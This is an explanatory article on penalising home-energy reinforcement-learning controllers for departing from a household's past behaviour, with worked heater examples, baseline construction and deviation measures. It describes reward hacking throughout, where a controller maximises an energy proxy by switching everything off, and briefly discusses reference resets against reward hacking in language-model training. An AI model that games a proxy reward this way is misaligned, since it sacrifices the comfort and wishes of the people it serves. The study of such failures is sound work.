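# Penalising controllers for departing from a user's past behaviour

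## Why an energy-saving controller switches everything off

A deviation penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an automatic controller's score when the controller acts differently from some reference behaviour. For a controller that serves a particular household, a natural reference is what the household has usually done, such as when people turned the heating on, which lights they left on, and how often they ran the washing machine. Designers add such a penalty when the score they can write down is too simple for the job. The standard example is a controller scored only on energy saved, which does best by switching everything off. The penalty lowers the score for doing this, because almost every household usually has something running.

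### Controllers, policies and rewards

A controller, such as a wall thermostat, reads measurements and sets equipment in response. Nagy, Henze and colleagues (2023), in *Ten questions concerning reinforcement learning for building energy management*, write thermostats and similar controllers as u = π(m), where m is the measurements, u is the equipment settings, and π is a rule that an engineer fixed in advance. This rule is called the policy. In general, a policy gives an action for every situation the controller can meet, or a probability for each action if the controller chooses partly at random.

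An ordinary thermostat does not switch the heating off for good, because its designer gave it a temperature to hold. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) gives the conventional targets as 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer. A thermostat with a fixed target also heats the house when it is empty. The same review puts the possible saving from thermostats that follow occupancy and adapt their targets at 30 to 50 per cent, but writing such a rule by hand for each building takes expertise and time.

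Reinforcement learning produces the rule without the designer having to write it. The designer instead supplies a reward, a number given after each step that measures how well the step went. The learning algorithm tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and adjusts the policy towards whatever gives the highest total over time. (Rewards in the distant future usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.) The reward is the only place where the designer specifies the goal. As Nagy and colleagues note, a reinforcement learner in its basic form has no separate place for limits such as a minimum temperature, so the designer has to include them in the reward as penalties.

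It matters a great deal whether the number a controller maximises measures the right thing. The true reward is what the user wants, including everything that nobody wrote down. The proxy reward is the measurable quantity that the designer gives the controller to maximise. For an energy-saving controller, the obvious proxy is the negative of the energy used, since every home has a meter.

The best policy under that proxy is to switch everything off and leave it off. Energy use in any step is zero or more, so the reward in any step is zero or less, and so is any discounted sum of such rewards. Leaving everything off gives a total reward of exactly zero, so no policy can do better, and a policy that sometimes uses energy does strictly worse. This holds for any house, weather, discount factor or learning algorithm, and a better algorithm only finds this policy sooner.

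Gupta, Bhambri and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning based approach for User-Centric Power Optimization*, call turning off every device "the trivial solution" for a smart-home controller, and they add a second reward for user satisfaction to avoid it. Such a policy is called degenerate because it scores best on the proxy by giving up the service the controller exists to provide.

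### A house with one heater

A small example makes the gap between the two rewards easy to compute. A house has one heater, which is either on or off in each hour, and the user is either at home or away. Before the controller arrived, the user ran the heater by hand, and a meter logged the result. The shares of logged hours were:

| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Away | 0.25 | 0.25 |

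The user almost always heats the house when in it, and forgets to turn the heater off about half the times they leave.

The proxy reward is −2 for each hour the heater is on and 0 otherwise. The true reward is −3 for each hour someone is at home in the cold, −2 for each hour spent heating an empty house, and 0 for every other hour. Heating an occupied house has a true reward of 0 because the user considers that energy well spent. These true values are stipulated, since in a real house the designer has the log and the meter, but nobody has a table of what each hour was worth.

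Three policies are worth comparing. The first copies the user, including the user's mistakes, so the heater is on in 96 per cent of occupied hours and half of the empty ones. The second keeps everything off. The third turns the heater on exactly when someone is home.

| Policy | Share of hours heated | Proxy reward per hour | True reward per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the user | 0.73 | −1.46 | −0.56 |
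| All off | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| On exactly when home | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0 |

Under the proxy, copying the user incurs a penalty of 2 × 0.73 = 1.46. Under the true reward, the penalty is 3 × 0.02 for the cold hours plus 2 × 0.25 for the wasted ones, or 0.56 in total. Switching everything off leaves the user cold for half of all hours, so its true penalty is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

The proxy correctly ranks the third policy above the first. A controller that moves from the user's habits to heating only when someone is home gains 0.46 by the proxy and 0.56 by the true reward. But moving from there to switching everything off gains another 1.0 by the proxy and loses 1.5 by the true reward, which leaves the user much worse off than before anyone installed a controller. This is usually called reward hacking, which means optimising a proxy until the true reward falls below what the baseline achieves.

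### What the reward leaves out

Is this a quirk of heaters? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a general account of when it happens. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, each of which a person values, and they assume four things:

- The person's utility is continuous, and it rises strictly with every attribute.
- A shared constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also rises strictly with every attribute, so at the limit more of one thing means less of another.
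- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The machine maximises a proxy that rises strictly with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and it pushes that proxy as far as it will go.

Their first theorem is that if the state settles, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is by contradiction. If an ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, which would loosen the constraint, and use the slack to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have settled.

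The heating example fits this closely. Let e be the proxy reward per hour, and let c be the comfort score, −3 times the share of hours that are occupied and cold. The true reward is e + (5/3)c + 1, which rises with both e and c. Every possible policy satisfies the shared constraint 3e + 2c ≤ −3. (c also cannot exceed 0, but that limit does not matter here.) The proxy counts only e. If the controller leaves one more hour in a hundred cold, c falls by 0.03 and e rises by 0.02. The controller can repeat this trade until c reaches its minimum of −1.5, where the heater never runs.

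The same two expressions also explain why the controller helps at first. The user's own habits give e = −1.46 and c = −0.06, so 3e + 2c = −4.5, well short of the limit of −3. The shortfall is waste, which the controller can remove without reducing comfort. Once the waste is gone, every further saving has to reduce the user's warmth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same pattern for a content recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but can include only two of the four in the proxy. Total utility rises for a while and then falls, whichever two the designer includes.

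They describe the first theorem as unsurprising, and add that the end state may not even be a bad one. An attribute at its minimum does no harm if the minimum is tolerable. In July, for example, a controller that maximises energy saved would be right to leave the heater off. In their second theorem, they show that optimising any incomplete proxy drives utility below any given level, provided that the floor of some ignored attribute is low enough and that, for every utility level, the possible states with at least that utility form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, the second condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. It typically holds because returns diminish. The tenth unit of energy saved is worth less to the user than the first, while the warmth given up for it is worth more.

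Leaving the heater off does limited harm, at most 1.5 per hour for this user. But that limit depends on the user, and the proxy does not measure it. If the user were frail and the harm from a cold hour were 30, switching everything off would score −15 by the true reward and still a perfect 0 by the proxy.

How much of this applies to working systems is debatable. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, lists the paper's applicability to current real-world settings among the reviewers' concerns. The key assumption is complete optimisation. A weak learner, or one that engineers stop early, may never leave the range where the proxy and the true reward rise together. This matters little for a single heater with two settings, because the degenerate policy is about the easiest one to find.

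### Writing the missing terms into the reward

The direct fix is to add what the proxy left out. Building engineers mostly do this, using a weighted sum of energy and discomfort as the reward. In the heating example, the controller would incur a penalty of w for each cold occupied hour as well as 2 for each hour of heating. This works if w is above 2, because the best policy is then to heat exactly when someone is home, as the user wants. If w is below 2, the best policy is still to keep the heating off all the time.

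That second case occurs in realistic simulations. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a heat pump in a family house in Brussels and tried twelve comfort weights between 0.02 and 2. At the low end, not heating scored best, and the house accumulated 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort over a two-week test, compared with 59 under the building's ordinary controller. A kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort band for one hour, so the house averaged about seven degrees outside the band for the whole test. One of their controllers, which plans ahead with a model of the building, began to heat only at a weight between 0.07 and 0.11; the learning controllers began at lower weights. A designer has no obvious way to know in advance whether a weight is above or below such a threshold. Liebeskind and colleagues cite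 a review of 79 studies that found 68 different reward structures, with weights that the researchers had chosen by trial.

A small weight on comfort does not always lead to a cold building. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026), a simulation study, gave comfort a weight of 0.2 and energy and carbon a combined weight of 0.8, and its trained controller had no comfort violations. Whether a given weight is large enough can depend on the building and the choice of units.

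Some of what people value is also hard to measure. The reward in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) defines comfort as a temperature between 20 and 26 °C, with a penalty that grows with each degree outside that range. Better models of comfort include humidity and air movement, but the test system had no sensors for them. A household may also care about damp in the back bedroom, the noise of the pump at night, or the seedlings on the windowsill, and may not think to mention them until something goes wrong.

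Another option is to keep the simple reward and add hard limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments on the cooling plants of two commercial buildings, where the reward was exactly minus the energy used in each five-minute step. Those controllers did not switch the cooling off. They searched only among actions whose predicted effects stayed within set limits, and handed control back to the existing system when no safe action remained. This seems a good design for a plant whose operators already know which readings matter. But somebody still has to specify every limit, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints only move the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints and their weights. Their example of a reward that can't be written down is that of a self-driving car, which has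 to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort, traffic law and many other things that are hard to measure.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare specifying a reward function to writing a contract. Even careful lawyers can't write a contract that covers every event, and they argue that reward functions are likewise misspecified "unintentionally and unavoidably". If they are right, a longer list only delays the problem, because by the swap argument the controller will next sacrifice whatever is still missing from the list and competes with what is on it.

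### Charging for departures from the baseline

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two solutions. One is for a person to revise the proxy at regular intervals, before the machine has optimised any version of it too far. The other is to hold every ignored attribute at its starting value while the machine optimises the rest. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain for the person, provided the proxy matches their utility at those fixed values.

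The second approach works well in the heating example. If the share of warm occupied hours is held at the 0.48 in the log, the controller can save energy only by not heating the empty house. It then scores −0.96 by the proxy and −0.06 by the true reward, against −0.56 for the user's own habits. But the designer has to know that warmth at home should be held fixed, and a designer who knew that could have put it in the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the set of things to protect is large and mostly unknown.

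The general remedy gives up on identifying the attributes. It charges for departing from a reference as a whole, in the hope that whatever the user cares about is somewhere inside it:

reward = proxy − λ · d(behaviour, baseline)

The formula has three parts, and a designer chooses each one separately:

- The baseline is the behaviour or state against which the controller's conduct counts as a departure. Here it is the user's past behaviour, as in the log of the heater.
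- The deviation measure, d, turns a difference from the baseline into a number. It is zero when there is no difference.
- The penalty weight, λ, sets how much one unit of deviation costs in units of proxy reward.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use a formula of this form for a related problem, with states of the world in place of a user's habits. Their reason also applies here. They want to discourage disruption "without explicitly penalizing every possible disruption", and without trial and error for each new reward. They concede that a hand-written list can be enough for a system that works in a narrow set of environments. A single heater is a very narrow environment, and a well-chosen comfort term is probably the better tool for a real one. The penalty becomes more attractive as the number of devices grows, because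 there are more things that a designer might not think to list. A record of what the user did also often exists already, so the penalty needs no new sensors or questionnaire.

With λ = 0 there is no penalty, and the best policy is all off. With a very large λ, the penalty for any departure exceeds the proxy reward it gains, so the best policy is to copy the user, which gives a true reward of −0.56. In between, all off beats copying only while its penalty, λ times its deviation, is less than 1.46, the proxy reward it gains over copying.

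The remedy is promising because the degenerate policy of switching everything off differs greatly from how people behave. The heater was on for 73 per cent of the hours in the log, and the all-off policy contradicts the user's behaviour in every one of them. Heating exactly when someone is home contradicts it in only 27 per cent of hours, nearly all of them hours when the user had gone out and left the heater running. The penalty applies when the controller switches the heater off in those hours, just as it does when someone is in the room.

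## Building the baseline from a record of past behaviour

A designer has to construct the four shares in the heater's log, because a meter in a real house records only a long list of times and wattages. To turn that list into "heater on, user at home, 48 per cent of hours", the designer must decide how often to take a reading, which readings count as the same setting, and what else to record alongside them. These choices limit what can be penalised, because a difference that isn't in the log can't count as a departure.

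### From readings to device modes

Researchers have sampled at very different rates. Gupta and colleagues used readings taken 30 minutes apart from Smart\*, a public collection of appliance data. Verma, Bhambri and colleagues (2019), in *Making Smart Homes Smarter*, took readings from the same collection at 15-second intervals. Van Moffaert, De Hauwere and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-purpose Schedules*, logged an office coffee machine every six seconds, often enough to detect each cup. Half-hourly readings are adequate for a furnace that runs all evening, but they can miss the use of a kettle.

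Owners who join one thermostat manufacturer's Donate Your Data programme share their temperature settings, occupancy schedules, indoor temperatures and equipment runtimes, according to *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing* (2026). They also share their overrides, the times they manually reversed something the thermostat did.

Logs of past behaviour have gaps. Energy Trust of Oregon's *Resideo Thermostat Optimization Pilot Evaluation Report* describes a pilot in which the data connection to one brand of thermostat failed at times and some data went missing. A designer has to mark these gaps as missing data. If a program fills them with zeros, the user appears to have a habit of switching everything off, and the baseline starts to resemble the degenerate policy it was supposed to rule out.

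Raw wattages are also far too fine-grained to use as states. The furnace in Gupta and colleagues' data had about 17,000 distinct power values and the fridge 16,000, many of them differing only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Those two devices alone would give 272 million combined states, almost none of which would occur twice. So Gupta and colleagues grouped each device's readings into modes with k-means clustering, which picks k centres and assigns every reading to the nearest one. They tried values of k from 2 to 6 and kept the one with the best silhouette score, a measure of how much closer readings lie to their own group than to the nearest other group. This gave the furnace 2 modes, the washing machine, fridge and duct heater 3 each, and the kitchen lights 5, for a total of 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 270 combined states.

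Verma and colleagues added another round of clustering over the whole house, grouping combinations of device modes into 263, 242 and 240 household states for the three homes they studied.

The grouping is based on power, which is only a rough guide to what a device is doing. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a washing machine whose washing and drying modes draw nearly the same power. They accept merging the two because the difference doesn't affect energy use. A penalty for departing from the user's habits needs more care, because if a controller ran the wash again when the user wanted to dry the laundry, the modes would match and the penalty would be zero.

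### Choosing the context

Once the log consists of modes, the designer can estimate what the user does in each situation. The simplest estimate is a ratio of counts:

π₀(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

Here s is the context, N(s) is the number of logged hours in that context, and N(s, a) is the number of those hours in which the user chose action a. The result, π₀, is the base policy, which is the baseline written as a probability for each action in each context. For the heater, it gives 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96 for heating when the user is home and 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5 for heating when the user is away.

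Now suppose the house has no occupancy sensor, so the log combines "home" and "away" hours and shows only that the heater was on for 73 per cent of them. A controller that copies this baseline heats at random in 73 per cent of all hours, whether or not anyone is in. It uses the same amount of energy as the user did, but its true reward falls from −0.56 to −1.14 per hour because it leaves the user cold in 27 per cent of occupied hours and heats the empty house more often.

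Pooling harms the penalty more than it harms the copy. A controller that heats exactly when someone is home has a true reward of 0, and one that heats exactly when nobody is home has a true reward of −2.5. Both have a proxy reward of −1, because each heats for half of all hours. The pooled baseline is the same in every hour, so both also depart from it by the same amount, whatever the deviation measure. No choice of λ helps, because the baseline does not depend on whether anyone is home.

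Season can matter as much as occupancy. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the energy-saving controller behaved oddly when running the furnace. They suggest this may be because people use a furnace only in the colder months, while the data covered three whole years. Verma and colleagues included the hour, month and year when they clustered their readings. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Shi and Jones, 2025) treats outdoor temperature as a context when tuning a controller to occupants' stated preferences. In a two-month simulation, the method improved utility by up to 23 per cent over a baseline controller, though that gain reflects the whole method and not just the use of outdoor temperature.

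Occupancy is probably the context a heating controller needs most, but it is hard to measure. Van Moffaert and colleagues inferred who was in the office from activity on the computer network, but two of the six employees regularly left their computers on all day. Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, a review of 541 studies, list partial sensing and occupancy inference among the limits of smart devices. They also point out that residents manage warmth through clothing, windows and the choice of room, none of which a heater's log contains. However, in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025), a simulated controller without occupancy data performed reasonably by relying on the occupants' past feedback. This is plausible wherever people come and go at regular times, because the time of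 day then provides much of the same information.

A baseline can't include every context that might matter, because the log would hold too little data for each one. Twenty-four hours of the day, twelve months, two occupancy states and five bands of outdoor temperature make 2,880 contexts. A year has 8,760 hours, so each context gets about three of them on average, and many get none. Adding the day of the week reduces the average to less than half an hour. Van Moffaert and colleagues had 9,216 combinations of hour, ten-minute interval and people present, more than twice the number of ten-minute intervals in the month they logged. They estimated separate daily patterns for each person's presence and for coffee drinking, and generated as many artificial days from these as they needed. This assumes that the patterns are independent, which is false if, say, two colleagues always take their coffee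 together.

### Four kinds of baseline

The same log of a user's past behaviour can be used to build several kinds of baseline, which differ in what information the controller can still access once it is running in a house.

| Baseline | Data it needs | Availability at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed setpoint or average schedule | A few weeks of settings, or one question to the user | Always |
| Logged action for the same moment | A complete log of that period | None; it exists only in replayed data |
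| Probability of each action in each context | Enough logged hours in every context | Whenever sensors report the context |
| Trained imitation of the user | A long, detailed log, often from many households | Whenever the model's inputs are available |

A fixed schedule takes little computation and is easy for the user to inspect. Mirra, Silva and Analide, in *Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Smart Homes*, represent habit as the 15-minute slot in which the user usually performs each action. Their controller gets a reward of 1 for choosing that slot and −1 for any of the other 95. From 30 days of simulated data, it learned to open a day worker's blinds at eight in the morning. But a fixed schedule can't adjust when the worker is ill and sleeps late, and an average of past settings can be one the user never chooses. If the user sets 21 °C on days at home and 15 °C on days out, the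 average is 18 °C, which suits neither kind of day.

The logged action is the most precise baseline, and Gupta and colleagues use it. At each step, their training program looks up the state the household actually moved to next, which they call the "ground truth" state, and scores the controller by its distance from that state. This works because the data are a recording. In a live house, a controller deciding whether to heat at seven in the evening has no record of what the user did at seven, because the user has left that decision to the controller. A good score on recorded data therefore shows that a controller can match a record, but not what it should match when no record exists.

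Another weakness of replay is that the recorded user can't react to what the controller does. If the controller turns the heater off at six, the log at seven still shows what the user did in a warm house. A real user would be cold by then and might turn the heater back on.

Estimating probabilities separately for each context partly avoids both problems. Verma and colleagues used two million readings, taken every 15 seconds over nearly a year, to build a table of how likely a household was to move from each of its states to each other state. A controller can use such a table even on a day unlike any in the record, as long as it can identify which row applies. The heater's table has two rows, and the running example uses this kind of baseline from here on.

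A trained imitation replaces the table with a model that predicts what the user would do in a given context. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulation environment for managing energy in groups of buildings, includes one for thermostat overrides. It groups households by preferred temperature, then fits the probability that an occupant in each group overrides the thermostat, using only the hours when someone is home if occupancy data exist. The size of the change is estimated separately. Such a model can predict behaviour in contexts the log never covered by generalising from similar ones, but it can also assign high probability to wrong predictions there.

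### When the controller's own choices enter the log

Once the controller takes over, an entry such as "heater off, 14:00" no longer shows whether the user or the controller turned it off. If the designer keeps estimating the baseline from the newest data, the controller's choices are counted as the user's past behaviour. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as a model feedback loop, which occurs only when a system's decisions change the data that go into its next version. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports work connecting these loops to concept drift, a gradual change in the relationship the model is supposed to capture.

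Consider a designer who re-estimates the heater's baseline every month. The penalty is strong enough that the controller never cuts heating by more than 10 per cent below the current baseline, and it always cuts by the full 10 per cent. After twelve months, 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 of the original hours remain. Suppose also that the controller removes the waste first, and starts on occupied hours only when the empty house is no longer heated:

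| Months elapsed | Share of hours heated | Cut since last month | Cut since the original log | True reward per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | – | – | −0.56 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 10% | 34% | −0.06 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 10% | 57% | −0.56 |
| 12 | 0.21 | 10% | 72% | −0.88 |

The remedy works very well for four months. By the eighth month the user is no better off than before the controller was introduced, and after that the controller is reward hacking, although no monthly step was larger than the first. If the controller cut occupied and empty hours evenly instead, the true reward after a year would be −1.23.

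Re-estimating the baseline in effect lowers the penalty weight λ. The equivalence is exact when deviation is measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best policy for the heater then multiplies the baseline's odds of heating in each context by e^(−2/λ), where 2 is the energy cost of an hour's heating. If the designer makes this policy the new baseline, the next month's policy multiplies the odds by the same factor again. After twelve months the total factor is e^(−24/λ), the same as the original baseline would have given with a weight of λ/12.

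Small steps are a selling point in commercial thermostats. Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings* describes a feature of its Nest thermostats that lowers the heating schedule by a fraction of a degree a day, up to about 1 °C in total. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) reports the company's own field trial, in which 368 thermostats completed the programme over two to three weeks and average scheduled temperatures fell by about 1.5 °F. Nobody changed the temperature on 262 of them while the feature was adjusting it. Of the half of participants who answered a survey, 80 per cent said they had kept the new schedule and 9 per cent found it less comfortable.

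These people were beta testers, and most seem to have been content. The feature stops at the end of each campaign, and Google says that newer models restore a comfortable temperature if a change seems to have made the user uncomfortable. Without such limits, if each winter's campaign started from the schedule the last one left and lowered it by another 1.5 °F, the house would be 7.5 °F cooler after five winters.

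### Keeping the baseline from drifting

The simplest protection is to build the baseline only from data recorded before the controller was installed. The full 72 per cent cut then counts as a departure of 72 per cent, however gradually the controller makes it. The drawback is that the baseline stays fixed when the user's life changes. Someone who retires or has a baby will be at home at hours when the log shows an empty house. A sensor that detects whether someone is home solves part of this problem, but no sensor can make a record of a healthy person's habits show what they want when they are ill.

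Engineers who train language models face a similar choice, because they often penalise a model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, called the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that with a fixed reference the penalty came to dominate long training runs and progress slowed, so its training procedure periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared such resets with keeping the reference fixed and dividing the penalty weight by the number of rounds so far. In theory the two methods reach the same policies if every round runs to completion, by the same argument as for the heater, but in practice the resets did better. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that resets weaken the anchor to the original model, and for most cases recommends keeping the original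 reference and either strengthening the penalty or stopping training earlier.

The disagreement comes partly from different aims. Resets help when engineers want the model to end up far from where it started and have a separate test of whether it has improved. A household has no such test for the heater, because no log records the true reward. That favours the frozen baseline, at least as a default.

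Slow updating is a compromise. Each month the designer moves the baseline only a fraction η of the way towards the newest data. If the controller again cuts 10 per cent below the current baseline, each update multiplies the baseline by 1 − 0.1η. With η = 0.1, the baseline is still at 89 per cent of its original level after a year, but it falls to 28 per cent after about ten and a half years. The drift is slower but ends in the same place. The baseline is also slow to reflect real changes in the user's life, and about half of any change is still missing after six months.

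Updating the baseline only from manual actions looks like a better filter. According to Google's *Improve energy savings with your Nest thermostat*, the thermostat builds its schedule by learning each time the user changes the temperature. Verma and colleagues adjust their probabilities when the user moves to a state other than the one the controller recommended, and Mirra and colleagues give a user's objection more weight than the historical record. In the heater's case, the controller's monthly cuts would then not change the baseline, and a user who turned the heat back up would move it in the right direction.

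Manual actions still depend partly on what the controller does, so using only them weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. People correct what they notice, and a user who is asleep, out, or wearing a second jumper makes no entry. The designer has to decide whether to treat a missing entry as consent. The entries are also a biased sample of the user's habits. Someone who turns the heater on whenever the controller leaves them cold, and never has to turn it off, will look from the manual record alone like someone who wants heat all the time. The designer therefore has to treat these entries as corrections to an existing baseline, not as a fresh log.

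Electricity markets take a different approach and leave some days uncontrolled. Grid operators pay customers to use less at times of strain, so they need to estimate what each customer would otherwise have used. Utility Dive describes how CAISO, California's grid operator, averaged ten similar past days on which it had made no such request. A submission in CAISO's *Comments on 5/13 call* says that frequent control distorts this baseline, and proposes comparing customers with a control group instead. Leap, an energy company, finds the current method too restrictive. Its *Prescriptive Baselines in CAISO* (2025) explains that a battery needs at least five uncontrolled weekdays out of the last 45, and puts the loss at over 10 per cent of what such devices could deliver.

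A household controller could do the same by switching itself off for three days a month. This would lose a tenth of its savings but regularly provide new records of the user running the heater by hand. A control group is less useful here, since other people's habits are a poor guide to this user's.

### Occupants who adapt to the house

Even on a day without the controller, a user may not behave as they did before it was installed. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) distinguishes feedback loops that run through a system's training data from those in which people change their preferences in response to the system. A user who has lived with a cooler house for a year may have bought thicker curtains, moved the desk into the warmest room, or stopped inviting people round.

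Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021), in *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior*, studied this kind of change in simulation. Their simulated occupants are reinforcement learners that divide their time between resting, leisure and exercise, and adjust temperature and humidity to stay comfortable. The smart home learns to set the temperature and humidity in advance, and receives a reward of −1 each time the occupant changes a setting. Suman and colleagues trained each occupant alone for 350 episodes, then with the smart home for another 150, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

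| Occupant | Steps spent adjusting, without → with smart home | Occupant's mean reward, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| A, the standard model | 21 → 11 | 253 → 260 |
| B, slightly different comfort preferences | 13 → 8 | 255 → 256 |
| C, different preferences and a different reward | 26 → 36 | 264 → 197 |
| D, preferences like A's but a different reward | 22 → 26 | 255 → 201 |

Occupants A and B did what a designer would hope for. C and D differ in that they tolerate a narrower comfort range and gain some relief from leaving an activity when conditions are uncomfortable. With the smart home present, C began to abandon activities before finishing them. The frequent switching kept the smart home from learning what C wanted during any one activity, so C had to make still more adjustments. D also switched more often. (One passage of the paper describes D as better off with the smart home, but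 its own figures show the reverse.)

No people took part in the study, and its results depend heavily on the reward that Suman and colleagues gave C and D. The study still shows that a house that learns from its occupant's corrections can change their behaviour, even when nobody designed it to. A log of C's manual actions under the smart home would exclude the controller's choices but would still be a misleading record of how C lived before.

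Suman and colleagues also put two occupants, A and B, in one house. Before the smart home was introduced, B made 11 adjustments and A made 6. The smart home became biased towards B, who gave it more feedback. A baseline built only from manual actions would have the same bias in a shared house, because the person who adjusted the dial most often would define what is usual for everyone.

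## Counting differences from what the user would have done

With a baseline in place, the designer's next choice is the deviation measure, d. The simplest measures look at one moment at a time and compare what the controller does with what the user would have done. Four of them recur in home and building control. In the formulas, a superscript 0 marks the value that the baseline gives:

- Device modes: d is the number of devices i for which mᵢ ≠ mᵢ⁰, where mᵢ is the mode of device i.
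- Power: d = Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Pᵢ⁰|, the total difference in watts, or the Euclidean distance √Σᵢ(Pᵢ − Pᵢ⁰)².
- Temperature: d = |T − T⁰|, in degrees.
- Delay: d = max(0, t − t⁰), the number of hours by which an appliance starts later than usual.

A count of modes treats every device alike, so a router that is off and a lamp one step too dim both add 1. A power distance weights devices by consumption, so switching off a 2,000-watt heater counts 200 times as much as switching off a 10-watt router, even though the household may notice the loss of the router sooner. The Euclidean version also gives a smaller distance when the same total change is spread over several devices. Cutting 100 watts from each of two devices gives a distance of 141, while cutting 200 watts from one gives 200.

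Temperature is a result, not an action, so a controller with a temperature penalty can heat early or with a different device without incurring it, as long as the room is as warm as usual.

A delay penalty determines how much money a controller must save to justify waiting. Kaplar, Vidaković and colleagues (2024), in *House Energy Management System, for balancing Electricity Costs and Residential Comfort*, use a German tariff that falls from €0.30 to €0.20 per kilowatt-hour at midnight. Postponing a one-kilowatt-hour wash from 8 p.m. until midnight saves 10 cents, so a controller waits if the penalty is below 2.5 cents per hour of delay. The delay can't be calculated for an appliance that never starts. Kaplar and colleagues apply a fixed penalty if a device has not run by the end of the day. They added it because training was unstable without it, but it also covers this case.

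### The heater under a linear count

For the heater, the most natural measure is the share of hours in which the heating differs from the user's habit. Let h be the share of occupied hours that the controller heats, and a the share of empty ones. The user's values are 0.96 and 0.5, and the user is home half the time, so

d = 0.5·|h − 0.96| + 0.5·|a − 0.5|

Each hour of heating that the controller removes saves 2 in energy and adds λ in penalty, whether or not anyone is home. If λ is below 2, the best policy is to keep the heating off at all times. If λ is above 2, the best policy is to copy the user exactly. Heating more than the user did is never worthwhile, because each extra hour adds 2 in energy and λ in penalty.

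| Policy | Deviation | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 3 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the user | 0 | −1.46 | −1.46 | −1.46 | −0.56 |
| All off | 0.73 | −0.73 | −1.46 | −2.19 | −1.5 |
| On exactly when home | 0.27 | −1.27 | −1.54 | −1.81 | 0 |
| As the user at home, off when away | 0.25 | −1.21 | −1.46 | −1.71 | −0.06 |

No value of λ leads the controller to heat exactly when someone is home, because that policy beats copying only if λ is below 1.70 and beats all off only if λ is above 2.17. The policy in the last row, which removes only the waste, can at best tie, at λ = 2. At that value, every policy that only removes heating has the same score, including one that heats the empty house as usual and never heats the occupied one. The true rewards of the tied policies range from −0.06 to −2.

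This fault differs from the missing occupancy sensor because the log here records which hours were occupied. The baseline shows that the user heats far more when at home, but the count gives the same weight to a removed hour of heating whether the user is home or away.

### An experiment with five appliances

A power distance can have the same fault, as the experiment by Gupta and colleagues illustrates. Their controller operated the same five devices whose readings they had grouped into modes. At each step, the controller either moved each device to another mode or left it alone. The program then compared the resulting household state, s′, with the state s that the log recorded next, using two rewards:

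R_E = Σ −(P_s′ − P_s) / D

R_U = Σ |s′ − s| / D

The sums run over the D devices. R_E is the average power saved per device, relative to what the user did. R_U is supposed to represent the user's satisfaction. The total reward is R = W_E·R_E + W_U·R_U, and the designer sets the two weights.

As printed, the satisfaction term has the wrong sign. R_U grows as the controller's state moves away from the user's, and the total adds it with a positive weight, so the formula rewards deviation. With weights (0, 1), the best policy would set every device as far as possible from where the user had it. Gupta and colleagues report that this weighting produced the fewest disagreements with the log, so their program presumably subtracted the distance.

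Correcting the sign leaves another problem. The paper defines a state as a list of the devices' power consumption, so if the controller only turns devices down, its distance from the user's state is exactly the power it saves. The corrected reward is then (W_E − W_U) times the saving, which makes turning everything down the best policy whenever W_E is larger than W_U.

The experiment compared four weightings by clash rate, which is the number of devices whose mode differs from the one in the log. If three of the five devices differ, the clash rate is 3, not 3/5.

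| Weights (W_E, W_U) | Aim | Reward per unit of power saved, with the sign corrected | Reported clash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Energy only | 1 | Highest |
| (0, 1) | Satisfaction only | −1 | Lowest |
| (1, 1) | Both equally | 0 | Between the two |
| (0.3, 0.1) | Weighted sum | 0.2 | Between the two |

If the corrected formula alone determined the outcome, the weights (0.3, 0.1) would lead to the same policy as (1, 0), and so to the same number of clashes, but Gupta and colleagues report fewer. Their program may have measured distance in mode numbers instead of watts, or the learning may have stopped before it found the best policy, but the reason isn't clear from the paper.

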